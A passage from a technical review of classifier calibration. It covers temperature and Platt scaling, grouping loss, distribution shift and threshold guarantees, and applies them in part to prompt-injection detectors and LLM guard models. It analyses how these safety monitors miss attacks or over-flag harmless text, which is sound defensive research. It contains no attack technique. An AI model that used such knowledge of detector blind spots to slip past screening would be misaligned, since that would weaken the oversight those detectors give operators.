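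**Platt scaling** has a second parameter, an offset that can change labels. It replaces a two-class detector's logit z (here the attack logit minus the harmless one) with az + b, and the developer fits a and b by minimizing log loss. Detector A, the invented detector from the first section, scored two attacks at 0.99 and 0.97 and two harmless messages at 0.95 and 0.92. No temperature brings the harmless messages below 0.5. With a = 1, an offset of −3.2 changes the four scores to 0.80, 0.57, 0.44 and 0.32, which removes both false alarms. Platt scaling keeps the ranking as long as a is positive.

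**Histogram binning** sorts held-out texts into bins by score and replaces each score with the share of attacks in its bin. This can reverse the ranking. If many harmless security manuals score above 0.9, the top bin may contain 70% attacks and the bin below it 90%, so texts from the lower bin end up with higher scores. If attacks make up less than half of the top bin, the classifier labels every text in it harmless, including the attacks.

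**Isotonic regression** also replaces scores with shares, but it fits the bin boundaries to the data and keeps the new score from falling as the old one rises. It can create ties and move texts across a cutoff, but it cannot rank a lower-scored text above a higher-scored one.

The remaining methods are mainly for classifiers with many classes. **Vector scaling** gives each logit its own multiplier and offset, and **matrix scaling** makes each new logit a weighted sum of all the old ones plus an offset. **Dirichlet calibration** does the same as matrix scaling, but with the logarithms of the probabilities. All three can change the chosen class and the ranking. They also need more labelled data because they have more parameters. With eleven classes, vector scaling has 22 parameters and the other two have 132 each.

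| Method | Information used | Can change the chosen class | Can change the order of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | all logits, one shared T | no | only with three or more classes |
| Platt scaling (two classes) | the margin | yes | no, if *a* is positive |
| Isotonic regression (two classes) | the score | yes | only by creating ties |
| Histogram binning (two classes) | the score's bin | yes | yes |
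| Vector and matrix scaling | all logits | yes | yes |
| Dirichlet calibration | all probabilities | yes | yes |

None of these methods uses the text or its feature vector, so if a security manual and a real attack have the same logits, every method in the table gives them the same new score.

### Grouping loss

Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 texts a confidence of 0.95. It classifies 99% of the 900 familiar texts correctly, but only 40% of the 100 unfamiliar ones. In total, 931 answers are right, so perfect recalibration changes every score from 0.95 to 0.931. The new score is too low for the familiar texts and much too high for the unfamiliar ones. All 69 errors, 60 of them on unfamiliar texts, still have a confidence above 0.9.

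Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, study the part of the error that recalibration leaves behind in such cases, which is called the grouping loss. Let *s* be the confidence, *q* the true chance that the answer to a particular text is right, and *c* the average of *q* over all texts with the same confidence. Let *y* be 1 if the answer turns out right and 0 if not. The average squared error then splits into three parts:

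mean of (s − y)² = mean of (s − c)² + mean of (c − q)² + mean of q(1 − q)

The first part is the calibration loss, the second is the grouping loss, and the third is the irreducible loss, which comes from outcomes that the text does not determine. The split follows from writing s − y as (s − c) + (c − q) + (q − y) and squaring it. The cross terms average to zero because q − y averages to zero for each text, and c − q averages to zero over texts with the same confidence, which all share the same s − c. A similar split holds for log loss.

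Now replace *s* with any function of *s*. The best choice is *c* itself, which makes the calibration loss zero. The other two parts do not depend on the function we choose, so no function of the score alone can bring the squared error below their sum. For the 1,000 texts, the figures are:

| | Before recalibration | After perfect recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration loss | 0.0004 | 0 |
| Grouping loss | 0.0313 | 0.0313 |
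| Irreducible loss | 0.0329 | 0.0329 |
| Total | 0.0646 | 0.0642 |

This calculation assumes that every text in a group has the same chance of being classified correctly. If the wording of each text fully determined its label, there would be no irreducible loss and the whole 0.0642 would be grouping loss. A correction that could tell the two groups apart would assign them confidences of 0.99 and 0.40, but it would need information besides the score.

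Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that recalibration leaves the grouping loss unchanged if it gives different scores different new values. Recalibration that merges scores, as binning does, makes the grouping loss slightly worse whenever the texts with the merged scores differed in accuracy.

Grouping loss is difficult to measure because nobody knows the true chance *q* for a single text. Perez-Lebel and colleagues take texts with similar scores, group them by region of feature space, and compare how often the predictions are correct in each region. This comparison leaves out differences within a region, so it gives a lower bound on the grouping loss.

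One test used BART, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a statement such as "This text is about Science & Mathematics" is true of a question from Yahoo Answers. On the five topics BART had seen in training, its accuracy was 88.2% and no grouping loss was detected. On the five unseen topics, its accuracy was 71.1%, and isotonic regression cut the calibration loss from 0.091 to 0.000 but left the measured grouping loss at 0.015.

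In this experiment, recalibration removed much more error than the grouping loss that Perez-Lebel and colleagues could measure. But they fitted the correction on labelled questions about the unseen topics, and an operator usually doesn't have such labels when unfamiliar text arrives. Even with those labels, the grouping loss of 0.015 remained.

### Classes that overlap

Chidambaram and Ge (2023) prove in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* that even the best possible temperature can fail when there are many classes and some of them overlap, so that the same input could belong to either of two classes. They assume the temperature is chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities, which no developer has.

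The theorem applies to classifiers that fit every training example with a large margin and whose logits change little close to a training example. In an overlap, such a classifier will often be sure of one class because a nearby training example happened to have that label. Chidambaram and Ge measure the error by the extra log loss compared with the true probabilities. With k classes, they show that this error is at least of the order of

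(1 − α − 1/k) × log k

where α is 1 if the classes do not overlap and smaller if they overlap more. Guessing uniformly among all k classes also has an error of order log k. As the number of classes grows, the best temperature is therefore no better than random guessing in this sense.

Suppose a text is equally likely to belong to class 1 or class 2 out of 100 classes, and the classifier gives class 1 a high logit and all the other classes the same low one. The temperature with the lowest log loss for such texts gives class 1 the correct probability of 0.5 but spreads the rest evenly over the other 99 classes, so class 2 gets 0.005 instead of 0.5. The log loss is then 2.3 higher than with the correct probabilities, compared with 3.9 higher for a uniform guess. This temperature also lowers the probability of class 1 to 0.5 for unambiguous texts with the same logits, even though the classifier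 is always right about them.

The proof assumes that all the wrong classes have similar logits at each training example. A real topic classifier that confuses sport with health often gives the runner-up a much higher logit than an unrelated class such as astronomy, and temperature scaling can then recover some of the lost probability. The theorem also concerns the whole list of probabilities, and in the example the confidence in class 1 was right for the ambiguous text. The bound only matters when there are many classes, so it is of little use for two-class detectors.

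Chidambaram and Ge's experiments, which use synthetic data and images, are weaker evidence than the proof. On two heavily overlapping classes, their temperature-scaled network had a log loss of 4.30. A very high temperature would have given each class a probability near 0.5 on every input and a log loss of about 0.69, so their fitting procedure must have stopped far from the best temperature.

### Cutoffs for prompt-injection detectors

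Shire and Kim tested temperature scaling on the two neural detectors they trained for PIDS-Bench. They fitted each temperature on ordinary validation data and averaged the results over five training runs.

| | DeBERTa, before | DeBERTa, after | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 | 2.02 | 1 | 1.82 |
| ECE | 0.0114 | 0.0052 | 0.0114 | 0.0049 |
| Brier score | 0.0116 | 0.0108 | 0.0153 | 0.0148 |
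| Hard-benign texts flagged | 0.3825 | 0.3825 | 0.4702 | 0.4702 |

The drop in ECE shows that both detectors were overconfident and that a single number corrected more than half of the average error. The last row had to stay the same, because a temperature never moves a score across 0.5. Shire and Kim acknowledge this, but they still present the test as evidence that miscalibration does not explain the false alarms. The same test would have left Detector A's false-alarm rate unchanged, even though its only fault is the scale of its scores.

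Their further claim that no order-preserving correction can carry scores so deep in the attack region back across the boundary is too strong, since Platt scaling with a large negative offset can move any score below 0.5. But every lower-scored text then falls below 0.5 too. If *g* is an increasing function, g(score) exceeds 0.5 exactly when the original score exceeds some other cutoff, so an order-preserving correction followed by a fixed cutoff can do nothing that moving the cutoff could not do. Whether either helps depends on how many real attacks score no higher than the false alarms.

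Shire and Kim's threshold sweep is the better test. As the first section described, no threshold met both of their targets, an F1 of at least 0.95 and an over-flagging rate of at most 10% on hard-benign text from public collections. On their test data, a detector must catch at least 90% of attacks to reach an F1 of 0.95, even if it raises no false alarms. The table shows how far a better threshold can reduce over-flagging under that condition.

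| Detector | Flagged at 0.5 | Lowest rate with F1 ≥ 0.95 | Range of lowest rates over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 46% | 24% | identical runs |
| DistilBERT | 46% | 28% | 12–39% |
| DeBERTa | 31% | 23% | 15–31% |

Moving the threshold removes between a quarter and a half of the false alarms, so its position is part of the problem. The remaining false alarms score as high as many real attacks, and a threshold high enough to remove them would miss too many of those attacks.

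The sweep may have missed useful thresholds at the very top of the scale. Shire and Kim selected their detectors' thresholds on a grid with steps of 0.002. If they used the same grid for the sweep, its last threshold below 1 was 0.998, a logit margin of 6.2. The sweep then could not separate attacks with a margin of 10 from false alarms with a margin of 7, although a threshold between the two would. A sweep over the logit margins would show whether it missed any useful thresholds.

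Shire and Kim also chose "oracle" thresholds using the labels of the hard-benign texts. No operator could choose a threshold this way, so the results are a best case. For DistilBERT, one such threshold flags at most 5% of the hard-benign set and still catches 79% of attacks in the ordinary test set. Most attacks therefore score higher than nearly all of the hard-benign texts, but about a fifth fall below the threshold. An operator who could accept missing that many would have a usable detector.

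The reported oracle figures for DeBERTa contradict each other. The lowest false-positive rate at any threshold that catches half the attacks is 15.5% in one figure, but in another the detector meets the 10% target while catching up to 92% of attacks. The second figure would also conflict with the sweep result, so the DeBERTa oracle test can't support a conclusion either way.

### When one temperature helps a lot

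Temperature scaling looks much more useful in a study of content moderation by Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*. Hu combined seven public safety benchmarks into about 1,400 items, half harmful and half harmless, and asked six open language models whether to flag each one. The score is the probability of the "flag" option relative to the "do not flag" option. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half the items and measured ECE on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits. The last three columns of the table, which cover all the items, are the same before and after scaling.

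| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Errors in the more confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 19% | 9% | 4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 27% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 15% | 26% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 40% | 10% | 12% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 10% | 54% | 25% |
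| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 85% | 8% | 33% |

Temperature scaling cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, so confidence matched accuracy much more closely. At a temperature of 9, an answer needs a margin of almost 20 to have a confidence of 0.9, so Llama-3.1-8B can give few high-confidence answers after scaling, whether right or wrong. Low confidence is reasonable for a model that gets only 54% of the items right, and it gives the operator a reason not to rely on the model.

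After temperature scaling, Llama-3.1-8B still flags 85% of harmless items. Reviewing the less confident half of its answers by hand would leave an error rate of 33% in the other half, with or without scaling. For Qwen2.5-32B, the same amount of review would leave an error rate of 4%. The difference comes from how well each model's confidence separates correct answers from errors. An operator who compared only the two models' expected calibration error (ECE) after scaling would miss this difference.

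The temperatures are much higher than in Shire and Kim's test because Hu's models made many mistakes on the items used for fitting. Shire and Kim's detectors were almost always right on their validation data, so fitting the temperature did little to reduce large margins. Hu also had labelled examples from the same mixture as the test.

Part of Llama-3.1-8B's problem may be a constant preference for one option, which an offset could correct but temperature scaling cannot. When Hu swapped the letters of the two options on one benchmark of harmless prompts and their unsafe counterparts, the model's false-alarm rate fell from 97% to 33%, and it missed only 3% of the unsafe prompts. Further training had a similar effect. A version trained to reason before answering flagged 17% of harmless items across the seven benchmarks, although it missed 21% of harmful ones. Its ECE without scaling was 0.109,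 slightly better than the original model's after scaling.

### Less confidence, the same missed attacks

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, tested temperature scaling on detectors that miss most attacks. Their test set contains 47,611 texts, 88% of them attacks. They fitted temperatures on separate labelled examples for the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 and for GPT-5.5, which they asked to state the probability of an attack.

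| | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, before → after | 0.821 → 0.571 | 0.801 → 0.607 | 0.221 → 0.269 |
| Log loss, before → after | 5.06 → 1.10 | 4.63 → 1.26 | 0.66 → 0.55 |
| Average attack score of missed attacks, before → after | 0.011 → 0.287 | 0.017 → 0.234 | 0.059 → 0.131 |
| Missed attacks, before and after | 39,119 | 38,135 | 7,163 |

Before scaling, the larger Prompt Guard had an average confidence of 0.989 that the attacks it missed were harmless. Scaling lowered this to 0.713, so many of these misses probably no longer count as high-confidence errors, but the detector still passes all 39,119 of them at a threshold of 0.5. Its scores also remain poor. Giving every text a score of 0.5 would produce a log loss of 0.69 and an ECE of 0.38 on this set, both better than the scaled detector's.

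The GPT-5.5 results show that a temperature can improve log loss while worsening ECE. Its temperature of 1.59 pulls every score towards 0.5. This reduces the log loss from the worst mistakes, but it probably also lowers many correct attack scores in a set where nearly nine texts in ten are attacks.

Lan and colleagues also asked what share of texts an operator would have to pass to a GPT-5.5 reviewer, starting with the detector's least confident answers, to let through at most 1% of attacks. For the larger Prompt Guard, the share was 91.89% both before and after scaling. The formula guarantees that scaling doesn't change the share, but it is high because the detector's most confident answers include many missed attacks.

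## Why a correction fitted on familiar text does not transfer

To fit a correction, a developer compares a classifier's scores with the right answers on a set of labelled texts. Using the correction later assumes that each score still means the same chance of being right. If *s* is the score, then

P(correct | s) in the fitting data = P(correct | s) in use

*Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) points out that temperature scaling depends on the assumption that the data used to fit it and the data it is later applied to come from the same distribution. Platt scaling and binning also depend on this assumption, which can fail even if the classifier stays the same.

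### A change in the mix of texts

Suppose a corrected classifier gives only two scores, 0.91 and 0.71, and both are perfectly calibrated on 1,000 labelled texts, a tenth of which are of an unfamiliar kind.

| Score | Familiar texts right | Unfamiliar texts right | All texts right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 684 of 720 | 44 of 80 | 728 of 800 | 0.91 |
| 0.71 | 135 of 180 | 7 of 20 | 142 of 200 | 0.71 |

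In use, half of the texts are unfamiliar. At each score, the classifier is exactly as accurate on each kind of text as before.

| Score | Familiar texts right | Unfamiliar texts right | All texts right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 380 of 400 | 220 of 400 | 600 of 800 | 0.75 |
| 0.71 | 75 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 110 of 200 | 0.55 |

Both scores are now 0.16 too high, and the number of errors with a confidence of 0.91 has risen from 72 to 200. Refitting would lower the scores to 0.75 and 0.55, but these would be wrong again after the next change in the mix. The mix matters because familiar and unfamiliar texts with the same score differ in accuracy. Grouping loss measures this difference. If the fitting data had contained no unfamiliar texts, the developer could not have seen it.

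### A change in class frequencies

Sometimes only the share of each class changes, while the texts within each class stay the same. This is easier to correct. About half of the texts used to train and test a prompt-injection detector may be attacks, but attacks are much rarer in ordinary traffic. Bayes' rule gives the correction:

new odds of an attack = old odds × (attack odds in use / attack odds in the fitting data)

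Suppose half of the texts in the fitting data were attacks, but only one in a hundred is an attack when the classifier is in use. A calibrated attack score of 0.95 on the fitting data means odds of 19 to 1. The prior odds of an attack are 99 times lower in use, so the corrected odds are 19/99, or 0.19, which is a score of 0.16. A score of 0.999 becomes 0.91. On the logit scale, this correction subtracts ln 99, or 4.6, from the difference between the attack and harmless logits. Platt scaling can subtract this constant through its offset, but temperature scaling can only rescale the difference.

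The formula works only if the operator knows the new frequency of attacks, and if attacks and harmless texts each look as they did before. If the harmless traffic now includes many security manuals, the formula no longer gives the right answer.

### Temperatures tested on new datasets

In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) tested whether a temperature fitted on one dataset also works on another. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa for three tasks, fitted a temperature on held-out examples from each training dataset, and tested the models on a harder dataset for the same task.

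- For judging whether one sentence follows from another, they trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, which covers more kinds of writing.
- For judging whether two sentences mean the same, they trained on questions from Quora (QQP) and tested on tweets (TwitterPPDB).
- For choosing the most plausible of four continuations, they trained on SWAG and tested on HellaSWAG, whose examples exploit weaknesses of pre-trained models.

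They also searched for the best temperature for each new dataset, which requires labels from it.

| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Accuracy | Fitted temperature | Best temperature for the new dataset | ECE on the new dataset, before → after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI → MNLI | 90% → 74% | 1.20 | 1.41 | 0.070 → 0.036 |
| BERT | QQP → TwitterPPDB | 90% → 88% | 1.34 | 2.91 | 0.085 → 0.072 |
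| BERT | SWAG → HellaSWAG | 79% → 34% | 0.99 | 3.61 | 0.126 → 0.128 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI → MNLI | 91% → 79% | 1.16 | 1.25 | 0.036 → 0.015 |
| RoBERTa | QQP → TwitterPPDB | 91% → 87% | 1.39 | 2.79 | 0.096 → 0.079 |
| RoBERTa | SWAG → HellaSWAG | 82% → 42% | 1.10 | 2.77 | 0.119 → 0.112 |

On the datasets used for training, temperature scaling reduced ECE to about 0.01 for both models. It also worked well on MNLI, because the best temperature there was close to the one fitted on SNLI. On the other two datasets, the best temperature was two to almost four times the fitted temperature, and scaling removed less than a fifth of the ECE.

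The drop in a classifier's accuracy on new text does not show how far off its temperature is. RoBERTa lost 4 points of accuracy on TwitterPPDB and 41 on HellaSWAG, but needed nearly the same temperature for both. A classifier can also become less confident on difficult text without any correction. BERT's average confidence on HellaSWAG was at most 0.47, the sum of its accuracy and its ECE.

Desai and Durrett report that scaling with a temperature of 0.99 cut BERT's ECE on SWAG from 0.025 to 0.009, but a temperature that close to 1 changes the scores far too little to produce that drop.

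In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested a classifier on text that belonged to none of its classes. They trained a small recurrent network to sort posts from ten internet newsgroups, and it was right on 95.5% of new posts from those groups. They then gave it posts from ten other newsgroups, so every answer was wrong. Temperature scaling did not noticeably increase the network's uncertainty on these posts, probably because the temperature was fitted on familiar text, where the network made too few errors to need a high one.

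Scaling can also make predictions worse. In a test on predicting ad clicks, Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced some of the input values, and the scaled classifier had a worse Brier score than the unscaled one.

### When the fitted temperature is below 1

If a classifier is underconfident on familiar text, the fitted temperature is below 1. That temperature raises the confidence of every answer, including the wrong ones.

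Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, fitted temperatures for two classifiers and two lung conditions on 202 chest X-rays from one collection. All four temperatures were between 0.75 and 0.82. On X-rays from another collection, average confidence on errors rose in all four cases, for example from 0.721 to 0.764. A temperature below 1 always raises confidence, so the agreement between the four cases is no extra evidence. The more useful finding is that ECE changed by at most 0.006, so an operator who checked only ECE would not have noticed that confidence on errors had risen.

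Brom and Weigang fitted a temperature of 0.40 to one version of Laya, an open-weight typed decision model. On English requests like those used for fitting, this cut expected calibration error from 0.232 to 0.022, so the correction was right for familiar text. But with two options, the same temperature raises a confidence of 0.80 to 0.97, so any errors the model makes at 0.80 on unfamiliar text become high-confidence errors.

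### Thresholds with a guarantee

Many operators accept answers whose confidence is above a threshold and send the rest to people. They do not need exact probabilities, but they want, say, 95% of the accepted answers to be right. Most of Brom and Weigang's audit concerns such thresholds.

The simplest way to choose a confidence threshold is to take the lowest one at which the accepted answers in a labelled sample reach the target accuracy. But the sample's accuracy is about as likely to be too high as too low, so when the target is demanding, accuracy on new text falls short of it about half the time. Brom and Weigang ran 190 evaluations in which the sample and the later texts came from the same source. In 147 of these evaluations, the simple rule missed the target for clearly more than 5% of samples.

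A stricter procedure, Learn then Test, starts at the highest threshold. It calculates the probability of getting at least as many right answers as the sample contains if the true accuracy were exactly the target. If that probability is 5% or less, the threshold passes and the procedure tries the next lower one. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. At least 95% of samples then lead to a threshold that meets the target. Even with no errors, a threshold needs 59 accepted answers to pass at a 95% target (0.95^59 is just under 0.05) and 299 at a 99% target.

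Learn then Test stayed within its 5% limit in all 190 evaluations, but it leaves more cases for people to decide. With a 99% target on Portuguese requests, Jev could decide 338 of every 1,000 on its own under Learn then Test, compared with 848 under the simple rule.

The guarantee holds only if later texts come from the same source as the sample. Brom and Weigang tested what happens when the source differs, using MASSIVE, a collection of requests to a voice assistant in 52 locales (languages or regional varieties). The models had to choose the intent of each request from five options. For Jev, thresholds chosen in English for a 95% target met it in only 8 of the other 51 locales, and Learn then Test did no better than the simple rule.

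Jev's scores stayed well calibrated, with an ECE between 0.009 and 0.030 in every locale, so its average confidence must have fallen along with its accuracy. But the threshold was so low that it accepted more than 99% of the English requests. Jev classified 96.2% of these correctly, which was 1.2 percentage points above the target. It met the target in every locale where its accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points and missed it in all the others. A threshold can therefore fail even when the scores stay calibrated, because lower scores become more common among the accepted answers.

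Small changes in the text had similar effects. Typing errors and other slips lowered Jev's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points on average, and thresholds chosen on clean text missed the 95% target in 9 of 12 noisy conditions. A version of Laya fine-tuned on clean requests lost more accuracy and missed the target in 11 of the 12. Even on new Portuguese requests from the same collection, the fine-tuned Laya was right 96.5% of the time instead of 97.5%, and thresholds from Learn then Test missed a 99% target in 30% of samples.

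Brom and Weigang also simulated streams of 9,000 requests that changed partway through. When new topics arrived and nobody adjusted the model or the threshold, accuracy among accepted answers was below 95% in 94% of the later blocks of 500 requests. When two pairs of labels swapped meanings, it was below 95% in 96% of them. Repeating Learn then Test for every block reduced these figures to 37% and 21%, but people had to label 302 and 572 of every 1,000 requests, respectively.

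### Repairs without labels from the new source

Importance weighting tries to give the fitting data the same mix as the new text. Each fitting text gets a weight, which is its probability in the new source divided by its probability in the old one. In the two tables at the start of this section, unfamiliar texts grew from a tenth to a half of the total, so their weight is 5, and the weight of familiar texts is 5/9. The weighted accuracy at the higher score is

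(684 × 5/9 + 44 × 5) / (720 × 5/9 + 80 × 5) = 600/800 = 0.75

This gives the classifier's accuracy on the new source without using any labels from it. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (2020) uses the same calculation to estimate expected calibration error (ECE) on the new source and chooses the temperature that minimizes it.

The method needs unlabelled text from the new source, and a given text must have the same chance of each label in both sources. The fitting data must also include every kind of text in the new source. If only one of the 1,000 fitting texts were unfamiliar, its weight would be 500 and the correction would depend almost entirely on that text. The weights may have no upper limit, according to *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020). Its partial remedy is to train the classifier to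 represent texts from the two sources in ways that are hard to tell apart.

In practice, developers have to estimate the weights, for example by training another classifier to distinguish the two sources. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) applies weighting to Platt scaling and temperature scaling, first with the true weights and then with estimated ones. It treats a correction fitted on labelled text from the new source as the best result that weighting could achieve. Even perfect weights would not remove the grouping loss, because the new score of 0.75 would still cover both familiar and unfamiliar texts.

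A developer can also fit one temperature on labelled texts from several sources. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) argues that a new source is more likely to resemble some part of such a pool, which makes very large weights rarer. This method requires labels from several related sources but no text from the new one.

A developer can also train a small network to choose a different temperature for each text. This can change how texts rank by confidence, even with two classes, so in principle it could reduce grouping loss, but it cannot change the classifier's answers. Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2021), in *An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification*, tried this with RoBERTa on a group of language tasks. Average ECE fell from 0.058 to 0.044 on the datasets used for training, and from 0.193 to 0.164 on other datasets for similar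 tasks. Even after this correction, the error on the other datasets was almost three times the original error on the familiar ones. The network learns from familiar text how to choose temperatures, so its choices may not suit unfamiliar text.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares three corrections for guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label users' prompts or chatbots' replies as safe or unsafe.

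- They fitted temperatures on XSTest, a small labelled benchmark of prompts, and used them everywhere.
- Contextual calibration gives the model an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats any preference for one label as bias. It then divides each label's probability by the probability it had on the empty input and rescales the results to add up to one. It needs no labels or sample texts.
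- Batch calibration does the same with the average probabilities over a batch of unlabelled texts from the new source.

The table gives the average ECE over the models and benchmarks they tested.

| Correction | Prompts (six models) | Replies (nine models) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.211 | 0.213 |
| Temperature fitted on XSTest | 0.205 | 0.198 |
| Contextual calibration | 0.215 | 0.264 |
| Batch calibration | 0.257 | 0.214 |

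No method improved calibration much. Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts, where it helped five of the six models but raised WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.144 to 0.241. For replies, it made five of the nine models clearly worse.

Temperatures usually worked best on the benchmark they were fitted on. With a temperature fitted on XSTest, Llama Guard's ECE fell from 0.205 to 0.094 on that benchmark, but its average ECE on the other six prompt benchmarks fell only from 0.298 to 0.291.

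Batch calibration can fail because it removes real differences in class frequency along with bias. If a detector correctly gives an average attack score of 0.95 to a batch made up entirely of attacks, batch calibration lowers a score of 0.95 to 0.50. On harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, batch calibration raised WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.063 to 0.306.

### A small labelled sample from the new source

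Fitting the temperature on labels from the new source removes the need to assume that the correction transfers, as long as the source does not change again. Brom and Weigang tested this on news headlines, tweets about finance, political claims and Portuguese news stories. Jev's ECE was 0.020 on the Portuguese requests but between 0.076 and 0.171 on these four tasks. The researchers fitted a temperature for Laya on up to 1,000 labelled items from each task, and its ECE was between 0.006 and 0.048.

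Good calibration did not always make the classifier useful. On the political claims, the models had to predict a fact-checker's rating on a six-level scale from the claim alone. Only 45% of Jev's 20 most confident answers were right, and no confidence threshold met the 90% target. Checking the answers against the labels showed that people would have to review every claim.

Labels from each language also improved the thresholds. With a threshold chosen in English, Laya without fine-tuning met the 95% target in only one of the 51 other locales. When Brom and Weigang chose each locale's threshold by applying Learn then Test to 1,000 labelled requests from that locale, it met the target in 35. But in the median locale it then decided only 45 of every 1,000 requests, so people would still have to handle almost all of them.

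Developers can gain more from labels by also using them to change what the classifier computes. When Šuppa and Kopčan used labels to reword Jev's questions, scores rose by 14.4 points because the answers improved, not because confidence was adjusted.

### Calibration across many domains

A single correction can work in several domains only if equal scores mean equal chances of being right in all of them. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, prove this for two-class classifiers. They also prove the converse, that if equal scores mean equal chances in every domain, one function of the score can calibrate the classifier in all of them. Suppose a score of 0.9 means a 95% chance of illness in one hospital and 85% in another. No function of the score can give the correct probability in both, and the classifier may be relying on features whose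 relation to the illness differs between hospitals. Wald and colleagues call such features spurious.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which calibration in many domains rules out any use of spurious features. It makes the following assumptions:

- The classifier is linear, and each class has the same frequency in every domain.
- Within each class, the features follow normal distributions. Some features have the same distribution in every domain, while the other *d* features are spurious, with means and covariances that vary.
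- The classifier is perfectly calibrated in more than 2*d* domains, and these domains differ enough from one another.

The classifier must then give every spurious feature a weight of zero, and it will also be calibrated in any new domain of this kind, though it may still be useless, like detector B in the first section.

The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. BERT's head takes 768 features as input, and if 100 of them were spurious, the theorem would require at least 201 domains. It also assumes unlimited data from each domain. Wald and colleagues describe the theorem as a motivation for their methods, not a full justification.

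They tested those methods on reader comments from Civil Comments, treating comments about each demographic group as a separate domain. The table shows the results for an ordinary fine-tuned BERT. The score is accuracy by group, which the paper describes as an average over groups in one place and as worst-case performance in another.

| Method | Group accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 63.7% |
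| Isotonic regression on all groups together | 77.0% |
| Isotonic regression that minimizes the error of the worst group | 79.0% |
| Further training of the top layers with a penalty for miscalibration in each group | 80.4% |

Ordinary isotonic regression, which ignores the groups, accounts for 13.3 of the 16.7 points gained. Like any order-preserving correction, it can change answers only by moving the decision threshold, so it does not remove spurious features. The other 3.4 points came from taking the separate groups into account, and only the further training could change which features the classifier uses.

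## How training produces near-certain scores

Classifiers give scores close to 1 because a larger margin always lowers the training loss on a text the classifier already labels correctly. The margin depends on only one direction in the feature space, so a text that is unfamiliar in every other respect can still get a near-certain score.

### Why margins keep growing

Developers usually train a classifier by minimizing its average log loss, or cross-entropy, on the training texts. With two classes, let *m* be the correct class's logit minus the other class's logit. The loss on one text is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Its slope with respect to *m* is −1/(1 + e^m), which equals the probability of the correct class minus 1.

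| Margin *m* | Probability of the correct class | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | −0.5 |
| 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.105 | −0.100 |
| 4.6 | 0.990 | 0.010 | −0.010 |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.001 | −0.001 |

Each training step changes the weights in proportion to this slope. The push towards a larger margin is a hundred times weaker at a margin of 6.9 than at 2.2, but it never reaches zero.

Larger weights lower the loss on correctly classified training texts and raise it on misclassified ones. If the classifier cannot get every training text right, the two effects balance at some finite size of the weights. But some training sets are separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every text correctly. Doubling those weights doubles every margin and lowers every loss, so the loss has no minimum at any finite size of the weights.

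Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast the weights grow. For a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on separable data, they prove that the weights after *t* steps are

w(t) = ŵ × ln t + remainder

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and the remainder stays bounded for almost every dataset. The growth is logarithmic because the slope is close to −e^(−m) when *m* is large, so the margin grows at a rate of about e^(−m), which gives m = ln t. Training ten times as long therefore adds about 2.3 to the smallest margin, enough to raise a confidence of 0.99 to 0.999.

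If a new text lies on the wrong side of the boundary set by ŵ, its margin in favour of the wrong class also grows in proportion to ln t, so the classifier becomes more confident in its error. Soudry and colleagues prove that one such text in a validation set is enough to make the validation loss grow without limit.

They also trained an image classifier with ten classes for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data):

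| | 50 epochs | 200 epochs | 2,000 epochs | 4,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the last layer's weights | 13.6 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Validation log loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.18 |

The network made fewer mistakes as training went on, but its log loss more than doubled. At 50 epochs, the log loss was 0.52 and the error rate was 12.4%, so the average loss on a wrong answer was at most 4.2. If nearly all of the final loss came from wrong answers, that average had risen to about 13 by the end of training, and the network typically gave the correct class a probability of about two in a million when it was wrong.

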